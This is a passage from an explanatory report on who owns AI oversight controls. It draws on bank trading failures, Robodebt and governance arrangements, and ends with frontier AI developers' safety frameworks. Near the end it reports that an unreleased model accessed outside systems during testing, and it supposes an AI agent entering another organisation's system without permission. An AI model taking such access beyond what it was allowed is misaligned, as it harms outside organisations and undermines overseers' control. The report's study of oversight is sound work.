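A separate investigation by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) examined only particular events and whether the people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its findings could not establish who should have stopped the scheme, because officials can act honestly and still leave that job to each other.

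### The six tasks compared

The table lists the main weakness in each task. Some cells describe a task that nobody held, and others describe one that people held but did badly.

| Task | Citigroup | Knight Capital | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The European system lacked a basket limit that New York had | The router had no check comparing the orders it sent with those it received | DHS designed the scheme alone, and there is no evidence that it had the DSS legal advice |
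| Set the threshold | Nobody reviewed an emergency limit for over two years | A $2 million limit existed but could not stop orders | The recommendations set no level of complaints or lost appeals that should halt a scheme |
| Operate | The trader overrode 646 warnings at once; a covering desk monitored unfamiliar orders | A technician missed one server and no colleague checked | Automated rules replaced the compliance officers' check |
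| Receive reports | The covering desk had the alerts but did not escalate them | Emails went to a group whose members generally did not read them | Legal advice stayed in one department |
| Act | The trader cancelled the order | No procedure covered when to disconnect the router | Ministers and senior officials had the authority but continued until 2019 |
| Test | Auditors found several weaknesses, but tests did not follow trades across systems | Reviewers did not consider a router malfunction | The inquiry recommended a body to audit automated decisions |

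All three cases involved a failure in receiving reports, but each needed a different remedy. Citigroup needed to prepare the covering desk for work it rarely did, while Knight needed to make one person responsible for the emails. In Australia, the advice had to pass from one department to another, and only an agreement between them could make that routine.

Testing was strongest at Citigroup, where internal auditors and compliance staff repeatedly found weak controls and warned the business. Their warnings did not ensure that the business dealt with every problem before an accident.

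### Other explanations for the harm

Poor design explains more of the Citigroup case than ownership does. Only about 0.3% of the $444 billion basket was sold. Hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped most of the rest, and an algorithm released the remaining orders gradually. These controls worked on a bank holiday without anyone's attention, which the 284 alerts required. An organisation that can choose between a reliable automatic limit and a named person watching a screen should usually install the limit first.

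Under a stricter test, a design fault counts as an ownership gap only if the organisation already knew of the fault or had the remedy, and nobody had the job of fixing the fault. Without this restriction, every design fault could be attributed to a missing owner, since someone could always have been responsible for noticing it, and the ownership explanation would be impossible to disprove.

Citigroup's missing basket limit comes close to meeting the stricter test, because the remedy had been in place in New York for nine years, but the FCA did not establish whether anyone had been asked to extend it to Europe. Knight's missing check on its router does not meet the test, because the reviewers had never considered that the router might malfunction.

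Cost pressure is most convincing as an explanation for Robodebt. According to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, the commissioner found that the Minister for Social Services' "welfare cop" persona made public servants feel pressure to cut costs. She also found that he had not asked obvious questions about the scheme's legality. An official with a written duty to report legal problems would have faced the same pressure, and might have softened or delayed the report. The evidence is weaker for the two trading firms. Citigroup had tried to fill its vacant post, and the SEC did not find that Knight had left out controls to save money.

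Weak management overlaps with missing ownership because poor managers may leave tasks unassigned and may also fail to follow up on those they have assigned. At Citigroup, the failure to follow up is easier to document. The PRA raised weaknesses in the firm's controls every year from 2018 to 2021. Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had found, but the PRA concluded that the firm had not acted quickly enough.

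Knight's managers drew narrow lessons from an earlier incident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A named owner for incident reviews might have raised that question if the job had covered the whole firm, not just the desk that lost the money.

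### The bias in studying failures

Cases like these can show how a missing owner contributes to harm, but not how much it raises the risk. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 companies have a control without an owner, and that 20 of the 1,000 suffer a serious failure. If missing owners made no difference, about 16 of the 20 failures would occur at companies with this gap. An investigator who read only those 20 files would find the gap in 80% of them and might wrongly blame it for the failures. To judge whether the gap raises the risk, the investigator would also need to know how common it is among the 980 companies without a serious failure.

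Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 97 emails at Knight seem impossible to miss now that their meaning is known, but the SEC did not report how many similar messages the same staff received on ordinary mornings. If they normally received hundreds of harmless ones, ignoring these was an understandable mistake, and the first remedy would be to send fewer messages. If they normally received none, the case that nobody was responsible for acting on the emails is much stronger.

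The investigators' responsibilities also influenced what they found, which may explain some of the difference between the cases. The FCA, PRA and SEC were enforcing rules about firms' controls, and both firms settled, so the published findings concentrate on controls that breached those rules. The Royal Commission could look more widely at ministers, lawyers and the public service, and it found political pressure.

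Some control failures go uninvestigated because a disabled control sends no alerts. In January 2021 a software bug switched off a Citigroup control that should have caught duplicate orders, and the firm's monitoring teams did not notice. Four months later Citigroup's router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange spotted the problem and told Citigroup.

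## Ownership and reporting arrangements that organisations have tried

Organisations have tried five main arrangements for who receives a warning and acts on it. They have given oversight controls to a central risk team, a manager in the business unit, risk staff who work in that unit, a committee, or one senior official.

The table shows how each arrangement would work for override monitoring at the invented insurer. Its entries follow from the three lines model and each team's usual duties. Real organisations often combine several arrangements.

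| Arrangement | Control owner | Operator | Tester | Who hears of a breach | Characteristic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central second-line team | Head of model risk | Claims department | Internal audit | Head of model risk | Claims managers treat the system as someone else's problem |
| Owner in the business unit | Head of claims | Claims analyst and handlers | AI governance and internal audit | Head of claims | The department judges its own work |
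| Risk staff inside the business unit | Head of claims | A risk manager in the claims department | Operational risk and internal audit | The risk manager, then the head of claims | The risk manager depends on the colleagues under review |
| Cross-functional committee | Committee chair | Claims department | Internal audit | The committee, at its next meeting | Nobody acts between meetings |
| Single senior official | Chief AI officer | Claims department | Internal audit | Chief AI officer | One person answers for too many systems |

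Some examples come from Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, investment firms and other partners led by the Singapore regulator MAS. Its March 2026 toolkit contains an executive handbook, an operational handbook, and case studies on DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm, according to Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*. The first of the executive handbook's 17 considerations is to establish a clear operating model in which the board and senior managers are accountable, according to the law firm Linklaters.

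The consortium's members appear to place this work in different departments. The trade publication QA Financial quotes DBS's chief analytics officer, who works in a function that builds AI, and Prudential's group chief technology risk officer, who works in a function that manages AI risks. These officials may speak for the project without owning its controls.

### Central ownership in the second line

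Lloyds Banking Group, a UK bank, has given its model risk office ultimate responsibility for rolling out AI systems, with the stated aim of clear accountability for the technology's hazards. Suzanne Brink, who leads the group's responsible AI work, said this put "true accountability" in the second line, according to *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*.

The article's summary is slightly narrower and makes the office accountable for managing the *risk* of the roll-out. An office responsible for the roll-out itself has a reason to approve doubtful systems, because it has to answer for delays and missed savings. If it is responsible only for the risk, it can refuse a system without missing its targets.

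Brink's statement settles who is accountable, but each control still needs someone to operate it and someone to test it. In a bank with three lines of defence, staff who use a system would normally record their overrides and send the figures to the model risk office. Internal audit would then be the only separate team in the bank that could test the office's work, since the second line can't independently challenge a control it owns.

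Central ownership has practical advantages. A model risk team is likely to have statisticians who can tell a meaningful change in the override rate from random variation. It can also spot a fault that affects several departments. If the insurer used the same supplier's model to sort claims and complaints, the claims department might see only the errors in claims.

A central team needs enough staff, however. *The three lines of defence* reports that the largest US banks estimated that their number of model validation specialists had grown tenfold after the 2011 US guidance, and that many still felt understaffed. A central team that must also answer for every AI system in use could easily fall behind on overseeing those that seem to be working.

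Central ownership can also make business units less attentive. Edward Sankey, a former chair of the Institute of Operational Risk, told Risk.net that first-line managers often find that compliance work demotivates their staff and are inclined to "let line two pick up the slack". He thought second-line teams added to the problem by taking on too much to prove they were useful. At the insurer, the head of claims might stop reading override figures because the model risk team reads them, even though only the claims department knows that a new daily target has changed how handlers work.

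### A named owner in the business unit

The alternative is to make a manager in the business unit own the control and periodically confirm in writing that it works. Knight Capital and Citigroup used versions of this.

Knight's staff disagreed about what they were confirming. Citigroup's inventory left out some controls, so a manager could complete every confirmation on the list and still miss a control.

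More specific wording would make it clearer what a manager is confirming. The head of claims could sign "override monitoring operated effectively this quarter" without having opened a report. A manager would find it harder to sign a false statement that included checkable details: "I received the October report on 3 November. The override rate on the fraud route was 19%. I suspended the route on 4 November." Internal audit could compare each sentence with the email, the log and the system's settings.

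The form also needs an option such as "I cannot confirm this", because most managers will sign if the only alternative is to miss the deadline. This option is useful if the response goes to a named person who has to reply and the manager suffers no penalty for choosing it.

Mayo Clinic's review of its alerts shows why it can help for people close to the work to own them. It took clinical staff and managers to link a sudden rise on the dashboards to the end of universal masking. The researchers recommended that the clinical practice own the alerts. If the central committee also keeps watching the figures, someone other than the owner is checking how each alert performs.

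Mayo's review is better evidence than a description of who is supposed to do what, because it found specific faults. But it covered alerts in general, not AI models in particular. A hospital that applied the same arrangement to an AI model would also need someone to tell the clinical owner when the supplier changed the model.

Some alerts at Mayo seemed to be compliance requirements, and a clinical owner may not feel able to remove an alert like that. Owners in business units therefore need a way to ask whoever can decide what a rule actually requires.

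### Risk staff inside the business unit

Some banks place risk specialists inside the business so that the people checking its work understand it. HSBC revised its three lines model to assign duties by the process a person oversees, regardless of their division. A Risk.net article, which is several years old and covers operational risk in general, lists five roles in the revised model.

Three of the bank's risk management roles are in the first line. Risk owners manage risk day to day, control owners fill several key roles across the bank, and business risk control managers help assess risks and controls. The second line has risk stewards, who sit in the risk function, and operational risk officers, who set the overall policy and framework.

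At the insurer, the head of claims would be the risk owner and the manager of the claims analysts would be the control owner. A business risk control manager would work alongside them and investigate the unexplained override rate. The head of AI governance would be the risk steward, and operational risk would set the rules for thresholds and reporting. These roles cover most of the work, but the insurer would still have to state in writing that the risk owner must suspend a faulty route.

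The embedded manager could visit the handlers, open the claim files and learn of a change to the daily target on the day it happened. This access solves much of the problem of keeping data far from the people who can interpret it. The manager could also have the statistical training that the rest of the department lacks.

Bankers told Risk.net that embedding risk staff had been costly and had left the first line top-heavy. Balbir Bakhshi, then head of non-financial risk management at Deutsche Bank, pointed out that the first line already includes IT and operations staff as well as revenue-earning staff, so most of a bank's employees belong to it. A small insurer may not have enough work for a full-time risk manager in every department.

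Independence is another difficulty. If the head of claims decides the embedded manager's pay, the manager may hesitate to report that the department's targets discourage proper review. The insurer could have operational risk write part of the manager's appraisal and let the manager report to operational risk without the head of claims' approval. The insurer should also move embedded managers to another department after a few years, before they become too used to local habits.

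The insurer Prudential has applied a similar idea to AI. Its job advertisement *Manager, Operations AI Governance* describes a manager who would lead the "strategic implementation and governance" of AI within Operations. The manager would establish first-line accountability and independent challenge, and oversee AI systems from registration to monitoring and incidents, in line with group standards. Placing the post in Operations should keep the manager close to the staff who use AI.

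But the same manager would lead both the implementation and the governance of AI. If a project were late, the manager might have to choose between finishing it and insisting on more checks. The advertisement's "independent challenge" could prevent this conflict if it came from someone who did not report to the manager. The advertisement is evidence of what the company wanted, but it cannot establish how the job worked once somebody filled it.

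### Cross-functional committees

A committee brings together people who each understand part of a system. The UK savings and investment company M&G describes an AI Governance Forum with members from areas including legal, security, compliance, risk, data, architecture and privacy. The forum evaluates proposed uses of AI and oversees how the company introduces it.

All the functions M&G names advise or support the business. Its list is not exhaustive, so the forum may also include managers who use the systems. Their input would be important for monitoring overrides, because a lawyer or security specialist is unlikely to know why claims handlers have started rejecting more recommendations.

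DBS, a Singapore bank, has a more elaborate structure. A Group Responsible Data Use Committee provides oversight and direction, according to DBS's *Singapore Fintech Festival 2025*. A cross-functional Responsible AI Taskforce evaluates pilots and advises on reducing their risks, and generative AI needs more senior approval than other AI, according to DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance*. The bank's operations division has its own committee to manage AI uses consistently, according to WatersTechnology's *Asia Awards 2025*.

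According to Yeo, the bank's framework requires staff to assess the risk of each AI use and evaluate it against legal and security requirements, ethical considerations and controls over deployment. Accountability extends to senior management and the board, and the bank tracks all its AI models in a central repository.

The operations committee can review systems with people who know the work, while the group committee can apply the same standard across the bank. The arrangement needs a rule for problems that concern both committees, because if an override report from operations suggested a fault in a model that other divisions also used, each committee might expect the other to suspend it.

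A central repository could help here if it records how models are used as well as the models themselves. For each use, it could list the workflow, who receives the override report, who can stop the system and a separate threshold for the override rate. For example, the bank's developers use CodeBuddy, an assistant that suggests code. They may reject many suggestions because they prefer another solution, so an override rate of 40% could be normal for CodeBuddy but alarming for claims triage.

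The research and advisory firm Celent, which gave DBS a model risk award in 2025, reports that the bank reviewed and approved more than 20 uses of generative AI. The average time for these projects to produce value fell from 18 months to two or three months. DBS had over 370 uses of AI and machine learning in operation, and 9,000 employees received generative AI training in 2024.

The structure does not seem to have stopped DBS from introducing AI quickly, but these figures don't show whether oversight improved. Approval may have become faster because the committees had learned which questions to ask, or because they asked fewer questions. Better software may also explain some of the gain. It would be more useful to know how many systems the committees restricted after launch and how long they took to respond to a serious warning.

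Committees are usually better at approving systems than at responding to faults. If the insurer's committee meets on the first Tuesday of the month and a breach appears the next day, the fraud route could run for almost four more weeks before the committee next meets. An emergency meeting takes time to arrange, and members may postpone a decision to wait for more evidence.

A committee can avoid this by delegating the power to suspend to one member, who then reports the decision to the others. The delegation should also let someone else act when that member is away. In its guidance for banks, IBM describes appropriate delegations of authority and escalation to board and senior committees as key to effective oversight.

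Organisations also disagree about which board committee should oversee these groups. In an opinion article published by GARP, the risk managers' association, the author prefers the board risk committee to the technology committee, arguing that AI risks cut across business lines (GARP, 2026). This arrangement would suit a bank whose technology committee also sponsors its AI projects. A board committee would still be too far from daily work to receive every override report.

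### A single senior official

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* instead recommends making one senior leader the overall AI governance owner, with enough authority and understanding to oversee all use of AI in the organisation. It warns that AI's complexity can leave gaps where nobody takes clear responsibility for outcomes.

The UK government's equivalent is the AI governance officer, who may cover an organisation, a directorate or a single team, according to the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*. A large department could therefore have several officers, and a system used by two directorates might come under two officers or none. The department could prevent this by assigning each system to a single officer.

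The toolkit also lets one person hold several responsibilities in the team that manages AI risk. This is sensible for a small public body, but it could leave the AI governance officer checking a system they helped to build. The officer would then need a reviewer from outside the team. The toolkit recommends that the departmental board approve the organisation's appetite for AI risk, so the officer does not have to decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

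*UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), combines a named accountable owner with an assurance board and a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. A system passes through four stages, from pilot to live service, and the question for the last is whether it is "safe, reliable, continuously assured at scale". This keeps assurance going after launch, provided the owner's appointment does not end with the project.

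US federal agencies have more experience with a senior official responsible for AI, since each must have a Chief AI Officer. A few still appeared to miss the April 2026 deadline for high-impact systems, so appointing an official did not ensure that every agency met it. The inquiry FedScoop described did not establish whether the officials lacked authority, staff or attention.

A common risk with this arrangement is that the same people both promote AI and oversee it. At the Swiss bank Julius Baer, Angela Carpintieri leads both internal AI developments, especially in risk work, and the AI governance and risk management framework, according to her Point Zero Forum biography. Her job title in LatticeFlow AI's *Setting Up AI Risk Management* places her in the chief risk officer's area.

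Someone who has built AI tools can ask developers better questions. But if the risk department uses a tool that its own AI team developed, another team should approve the tool and test the oversight controls around it. Julius Baer may well have arranged this. LatticeFlow AI presents the bank's framework as a success, but the company sells AI governance products and its chief executive appears with Carpintieri in the case study.

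An official at the top of an organisation can settle disputes between departments and demand missing reports, but the job becomes unmanageable if that person receives every breach report. A chief AI officer with 300 systems, each producing one report a month, would receive about 14 reports every working day. Managers closer to the systems have to act on most of these reports, so the officer mainly needs to know when nobody has responded.

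### Documented results and self-description

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a reason to make the arrangement look good. Brink described her own bank's approach, and M&G, DBS and Prudential wrote about themselves. The DBS time savings come from an award entry. These accounts are good evidence that an organisation created a role or committee, but weak evidence that the arrangement catches faults or stops harmful systems.

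Regulators and researchers give more detail about performance, but their evidence is mostly about problems. The investigations of Knight and Citigroup documented failed controls, and the Mayo study looked for malfunctioning alerts. Comparing these reports with DBS's award would make DBS's committees look better than business-unit ownership merely because different people collected the evidence for different purposes.

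Handbooks can collect practices that banks consider useful without establishing which ownership arrangement works best. For example, the Association of Banks in Singapore developed its *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026) with several large banks. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the approach drew on members' experience of more than 30 uses of generative AI in seven categories.

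A fair comparison would require several organisations to measure the same things. They could plant the same kinds of error in similar systems, count how many the reviewers caught, and time how long someone with authority took to respond. This would be expensive, but a consortium such as MindForge already has members with different structures and could run a small version.

### Central or business ownership

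The main dispute is whether oversight should belong to a central team or to the business that uses the system. *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that model teams are currently in charge at banks, while some bankers argue that AI is an enterprise risk that senior leaders should handle. That disagreement is about how senior the owner should be as well as which department they should be in. A senior leader could own AI risk overall and still let either model specialists or business managers run the controls.

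Supporters of central ownership can argue that it makes controls more consistent. If ten departments each set their own thresholds, some will choose ones they expect to meet. A central team can compare thresholds across departments, and it has less to lose when it reports that an AI system is slower or less accurate than the business promised.

Supporters of business ownership argue that the people who run a process can change it. For example, the central team may detect that claims handlers have stopped opening files, but the head of claims controls their targets and working hours. Making the head of claims responsible also prevents the department from benefiting from a risky system while another team takes the blame.

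The three lines model alone cannot settle who owns oversight controls, because bankers interpret it differently. A senior operational risk manager at a UK bank told Risk.net that risk taking belongs in the first line, but that in a mature organisation the lines should follow activities. On that view, a central specialist who runs an override dashboard does first-line work, whatever their department. Colin Lawrence, a former director of the PRA's risk specialist division, wanted to move senior managers into a bank-wide second line, because risks pass from one department to another.

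A third approach is to extend existing controls, which avoids building a separate AI bureaucracy. BlackRock's Marko Milek told QA Financial that the asset manager had adapted its existing work on information security, outside suppliers and models to deal with new AI risks. The approach works less well for problems that no existing team clearly owns, such as a change to a daily target that makes human review meaningless.

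The dispute becomes easier to settle if an organisation assigns each task separately. The business unit should usually act on the AI system, because it understands the consequences and controls the staff. A central team should set minimum requirements and check whether the business unit has acted. Someone outside both teams should test the control, including the central team's part in it.

The power to suspend need not be divided the same way, since the business and a central risk team can each hold it. Restarting a suspended route, or loosening its threshold, should require more evidence and the agreement of someone outside the business unit. Making a system easier to stop than to restart will sometimes cause unnecessary suspensions, so this arrangement is better suited to systems whose work people can take over for a few days than to systems that run payments every second.

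Small organisations may be unable to separate the roles this far. A clinic's manager might both own and run the control, but an outside doctor could review a few decisions each quarter. That would give the clinic some independent evidence without a permanent risk department.

### A report that leads to a decision

A report is useful if it requires a particular person to act by a particular time. The insurer could cover much of the problem by tracking two indicators, the override rate and the number of AI systems still running after their authorisation has expired. The threshold for expired authorisations should be one, because a single missed review means a system is operating without permission.

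The override threshold is more difficult because small samples fluctuate. Suppose the triage system recommends the fraud route for 100 claims a week, or 400 a month, and handlers normally override 4% of them. If claims vary independently, the weekly rate would fall below the 2% lower limit by chance in nearly 9% of weeks, causing four or five false alarms a year. The monthly rate would do so only about once in nine years.

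With a normal rate of 4%, the weekly figure would almost never exceed the upper limit of 15%, even with only 100 recommendations. If a fault raised the true rate to 19%, the weekly figure would exceed the limit about four times in five. The insurer could therefore check the upper limit every week and the lower limit every month.

Weekly checks would also reduce the harm from a sudden fault. If the fault began on 1 October and the insurer acted on a monthly report on 7 November, about 530 fraud recommendations would pass through first. If the analyst sent a weekly report on Monday and the head of claims acted by Wednesday, the number could be about 130.

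The report should go to the head of claims, because that person can suspend the route and change the staffing. Copies should go to AI governance and operational risk and state what each must do, since a recipient with no task may assume that others are dealing with the problem. For example, AI governance checks whether the head of claims has replied, and operational risk steps in if the reply is missing or inadequate.

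Failing to decide should also have a consequence. If the head of claims has not recorded a decision after two working days, the software could suspend the fraud route automatically. Suspension is more clearly justified when the override rate is high. When the rate is low, somebody should read a sample of accepted claims to find out whether handlers have stopped checking, and the route might stay open during that review.

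The person who can suspend a route also needs a tested way to do it. The insurer may depend on its supplier for the technical change, so the contract has to require the supplier to respond within the deadline. An insurer that waits until the first breach to check may find that the supplier has no weekend support. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* calls a clear response plan important but often overlooked. According to Linklaters, the MindForge executive handbook includes preparing monitoring and contingency plans before deployment.

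Supplier updates should trigger a report even if the override rate has not changed. According to Fintech News Singapore, suppliers can add AI to an existing product or change a model, and the customer's contract may not require them to give notice. The MindForge operational handbook includes an AI Card, a template for describing a product's model, intended use, limitations and monitoring. The insurer could ask for an updated card whenever the model changes, but someone in the claims department must read it and decide whether the old thresholds are still suitable.

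### A sample control record

The table is an example for the invented insurer, not a form issued by any regulator or organisation. A real record would give names and contact details as well as job titles.

| Illustration | Claims-triage system, fraud route |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect faulty fraud recommendations or inadequate human review, and prevent use after permission expires |
| Control owner | Head of AI governance |
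| Person who must act on the system | Head of claims; deputy head of claims during absences |
| Operators | Handlers record every decision and the reason for each override; a claims analyst compiles the reports |
| Approver | Operational risk committee |
| Tester | Internal audit, once a year |
| Override indicator | Above 15% in a week or below 2% in a month |
| Missed-review indicator | One or more systems running past their authorisation date |
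| Recipients | Head of claims decides; AI governance checks for a reply; operational risk intervenes if there is none |
| Deadline | Written decision within two working days |
| Response to a high rate | Suspend the route, or record why it is safe to continue |
| Response to a low rate | Experienced staff from another team read 50 accepted claims |
| Response to an expired permission | Stop the triage system the same day |
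| Power to suspend | Head of claims, deputy or head of operational risk, each acting alone |
| If nobody decides | A high rate suspends the route automatically; a low rate goes to the chief operating officer |
| Restart | Head of claims requests it; head of AI governance must agree after seeing evidence of the repair |
| Manual fallback | Experienced handlers decide whether to refer the affected claims |
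| Supplier change | Contract manager informs the claims analyst and head of AI governance before the update |
| Next authorisation | 31 March; chief operating officer renews, narrows or ends permission |

The head of AI governance remains responsible for the control, while the head of claims has an explicit duty to act on the triage system. The lack of such a duty had allowed the 19% override rate to continue. The head of operational risk can act independently if the department's targets make the head of claims reluctant to act.

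The insurer also needs enough staff time for the fallback. If 100 affected claims a week each take six minutes to read, the fallback takes ten hours of experienced handlers' time a week. The head of claims should identify those hours before approving the record, especially if a winter storm could leave the whole department with a backlog.

Other insurers would need different entries. LMA's *AI Adoption Toolkit* (2026) offers practical suggestions for firms in the Lloyd's insurance market (separate from Lloyds Banking Group), based partly on interviews with 11 industry leaders. It acknowledges that each firm's risks and governance needs are likely to differ. A firm with no operational risk team might give its chief actuary the independent power to suspend a model, provided the chief actuary did not build it.

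The insurer can test the record by sending a simulated breach while the head of claims is on leave. The exercise should run in a test version of the system, and nobody should tell the deputy in advance. Internal audit can then measure how long the deputy takes to notice the report, make a decision and stop the route, and check whether the handlers know what to do with the next claim.

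## How AI developers divide oversight responsibilities

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have to supervise technology that they are still developing, unlike a company that buys its AI system from a supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes how they test models for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release them.

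AI developers' departments do not correspond neatly to a bank's. A bank's business units use models to help them earn money by lending, but an AI developer's product is the model itself. The researchers who build it therefore also create much of the risk, and most of the harm could fall on people outside the company. Safety researchers are especially hard to match to a bank department, because they may build a safeguard and then help judge whether it is good enough.

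### Three lines for an AI company

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, made the first detailed proposal for applying the three lines model to AI developers. He found earlier suggestions, including one from the accountancy firm PwC, but none that specified who would do what. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used the model. Judging by public documents, however, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories used it.

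Schuett's first line consists of the people who lead research and product development. Responsibility starts with the manager of a single product or the senior researcher leading a project, and rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting responsibility at the top among several executives, because this can dilute it.

The second line contains the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams because, in his view, they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He would also rather extend an existing risk team than set up a separate one for AI, because a separate team could make it less clear who is responsible.

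Internal audit is the third line. Schuett thought that internal auditors at big technology companies often neglected AI's effects on society, and that AI laboratories usually had no internal auditors. He argues that directors need internal auditors because most directors work part-time and depend on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Outside auditors can help, but they may lack context, and companies may not want to show them sensitive research.

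He describes three ways a risk can go uncovered: nobody is responsible for it, two teams each assume the other is, or the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time. The first two are ownership gaps, while the third is closer to the problem of Citigroup's covering desk.

Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The favourable evidence concerned only internal audit. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. He acknowledges that there are no public data on how many AI incidents resulted from gaps in coverage. His argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning about how companies work.

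### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* now contains a similar division of duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter, which is for providers of the most advanced models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies that decline to follow it can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain enforcement powers a year later.

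The chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that sign the code commit to defining who is responsible for this risk at every level of the organisation. The chapter divides the work into four responsibilities and describes a way of allocating them that is presumed to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
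|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
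| Assurance | Advising the board or independent body on whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or equivalent, with outside assurance where appropriate |

The last three rows closely match Schuett's three lines. The code also assigns responsibility for checking the people who manage the risk, which the AI Act leaves open for deployers. It keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product development, which avoids the conflict of having one official both promote and oversee AI.

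A company could fill all four rows and still have an ownership gap, because the code allocates responsibility for systemic risk as a whole, which covers many individual controls. For example, the head of research may own the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, while no one in the department reads the weekly test results for the filter meant to prevent this.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

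Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and settles questions of interpretation.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

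The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the decision to proceed depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. Requiring a second approval here is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use the argument to justify almost any release.

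Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles the senior manager whom UK banks must make responsible for their model risk framework. But the officer also approves particular decisions and receives reports that the company has broken its own policy. An employee who believes the officer approved a model improperly therefore needs someone else to tell. Anthropic has at least one other executive take these concerns who does not report to the officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate.

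The policy does not bar the officer from also leading research. If one person did both, Anthropic would need another executive to fill the monitoring role that the EU code describes.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review deliberately does not assess whether the decisions were right. Knight Capital's annual certification shows the limits of this kind of check. Anthropic's outside reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the officer had both signed a Risk Report without asking whether the report had left out an important safeguard.

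In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The delay probably made no difference to safety, but the deadline had no stated consequence, so the company could change the schedule afterwards and nobody had to stop using a model in the meantime. The current timetable for Risk Reports also has no automatic stop if a date is missed.

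### Advice, decisions and oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides oversight among three groups. An internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) said that the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

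The Safety Advisory Group can therefore warn that a model needs stronger safeguards but cannot impose them. This protects the group's role as an adviser, provided the board committee learns when leadership rejects its advice. A committee that hears only about the final decision would not know about the disagreement, much like a director who never sees the insurer's override report.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document's section on allocating responsibility mostly assigns it to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's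 board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

Knowing which company to hold responsible helps regulators, but employees also need to know which colleague has to act. OpenAI lists seven people or groups who may propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and its lawyers run the process for making those changes. Neither the list nor the process identifies who would have to respond if a particular safeguard stopped working.

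According to the section on incidents, employees, users, regulators and journalists can alert OpenAI to a possible incident. A separate response plan sets out how staff judge its severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". If the incident is reportable, the company gathers the information and sends it to the authorities by the legal deadline. OpenAI does not name the role that decides whether an incident is reportable, though it may do so in the response plan.

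The decision to warn an affected organisation needs an owner because each team can have a good reason to wait. Suppose engineers discover on a Monday that an AI agent has entered another organisation's computer system without permission. The engineers want to establish the cause before anyone makes a statement, the lawyers want the engineers' findings, and the government relations staff want the lawyers' approval. By Friday, nobody has told the affected organisation. One person with a deadline could send a short warning on Monday and the details later.

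In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was a response to an incident in which an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

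The pause is better evidence than any organisation chart that the power to stop works in practice. But it is unclear who holds that power, because OpenAI described the board committee's authority as the ability to delay a release, which comes well after a training run. A new framework could settle this by specifying who may stop a training run and who must agree before it restarts.

### Councils and forums at Google DeepMind

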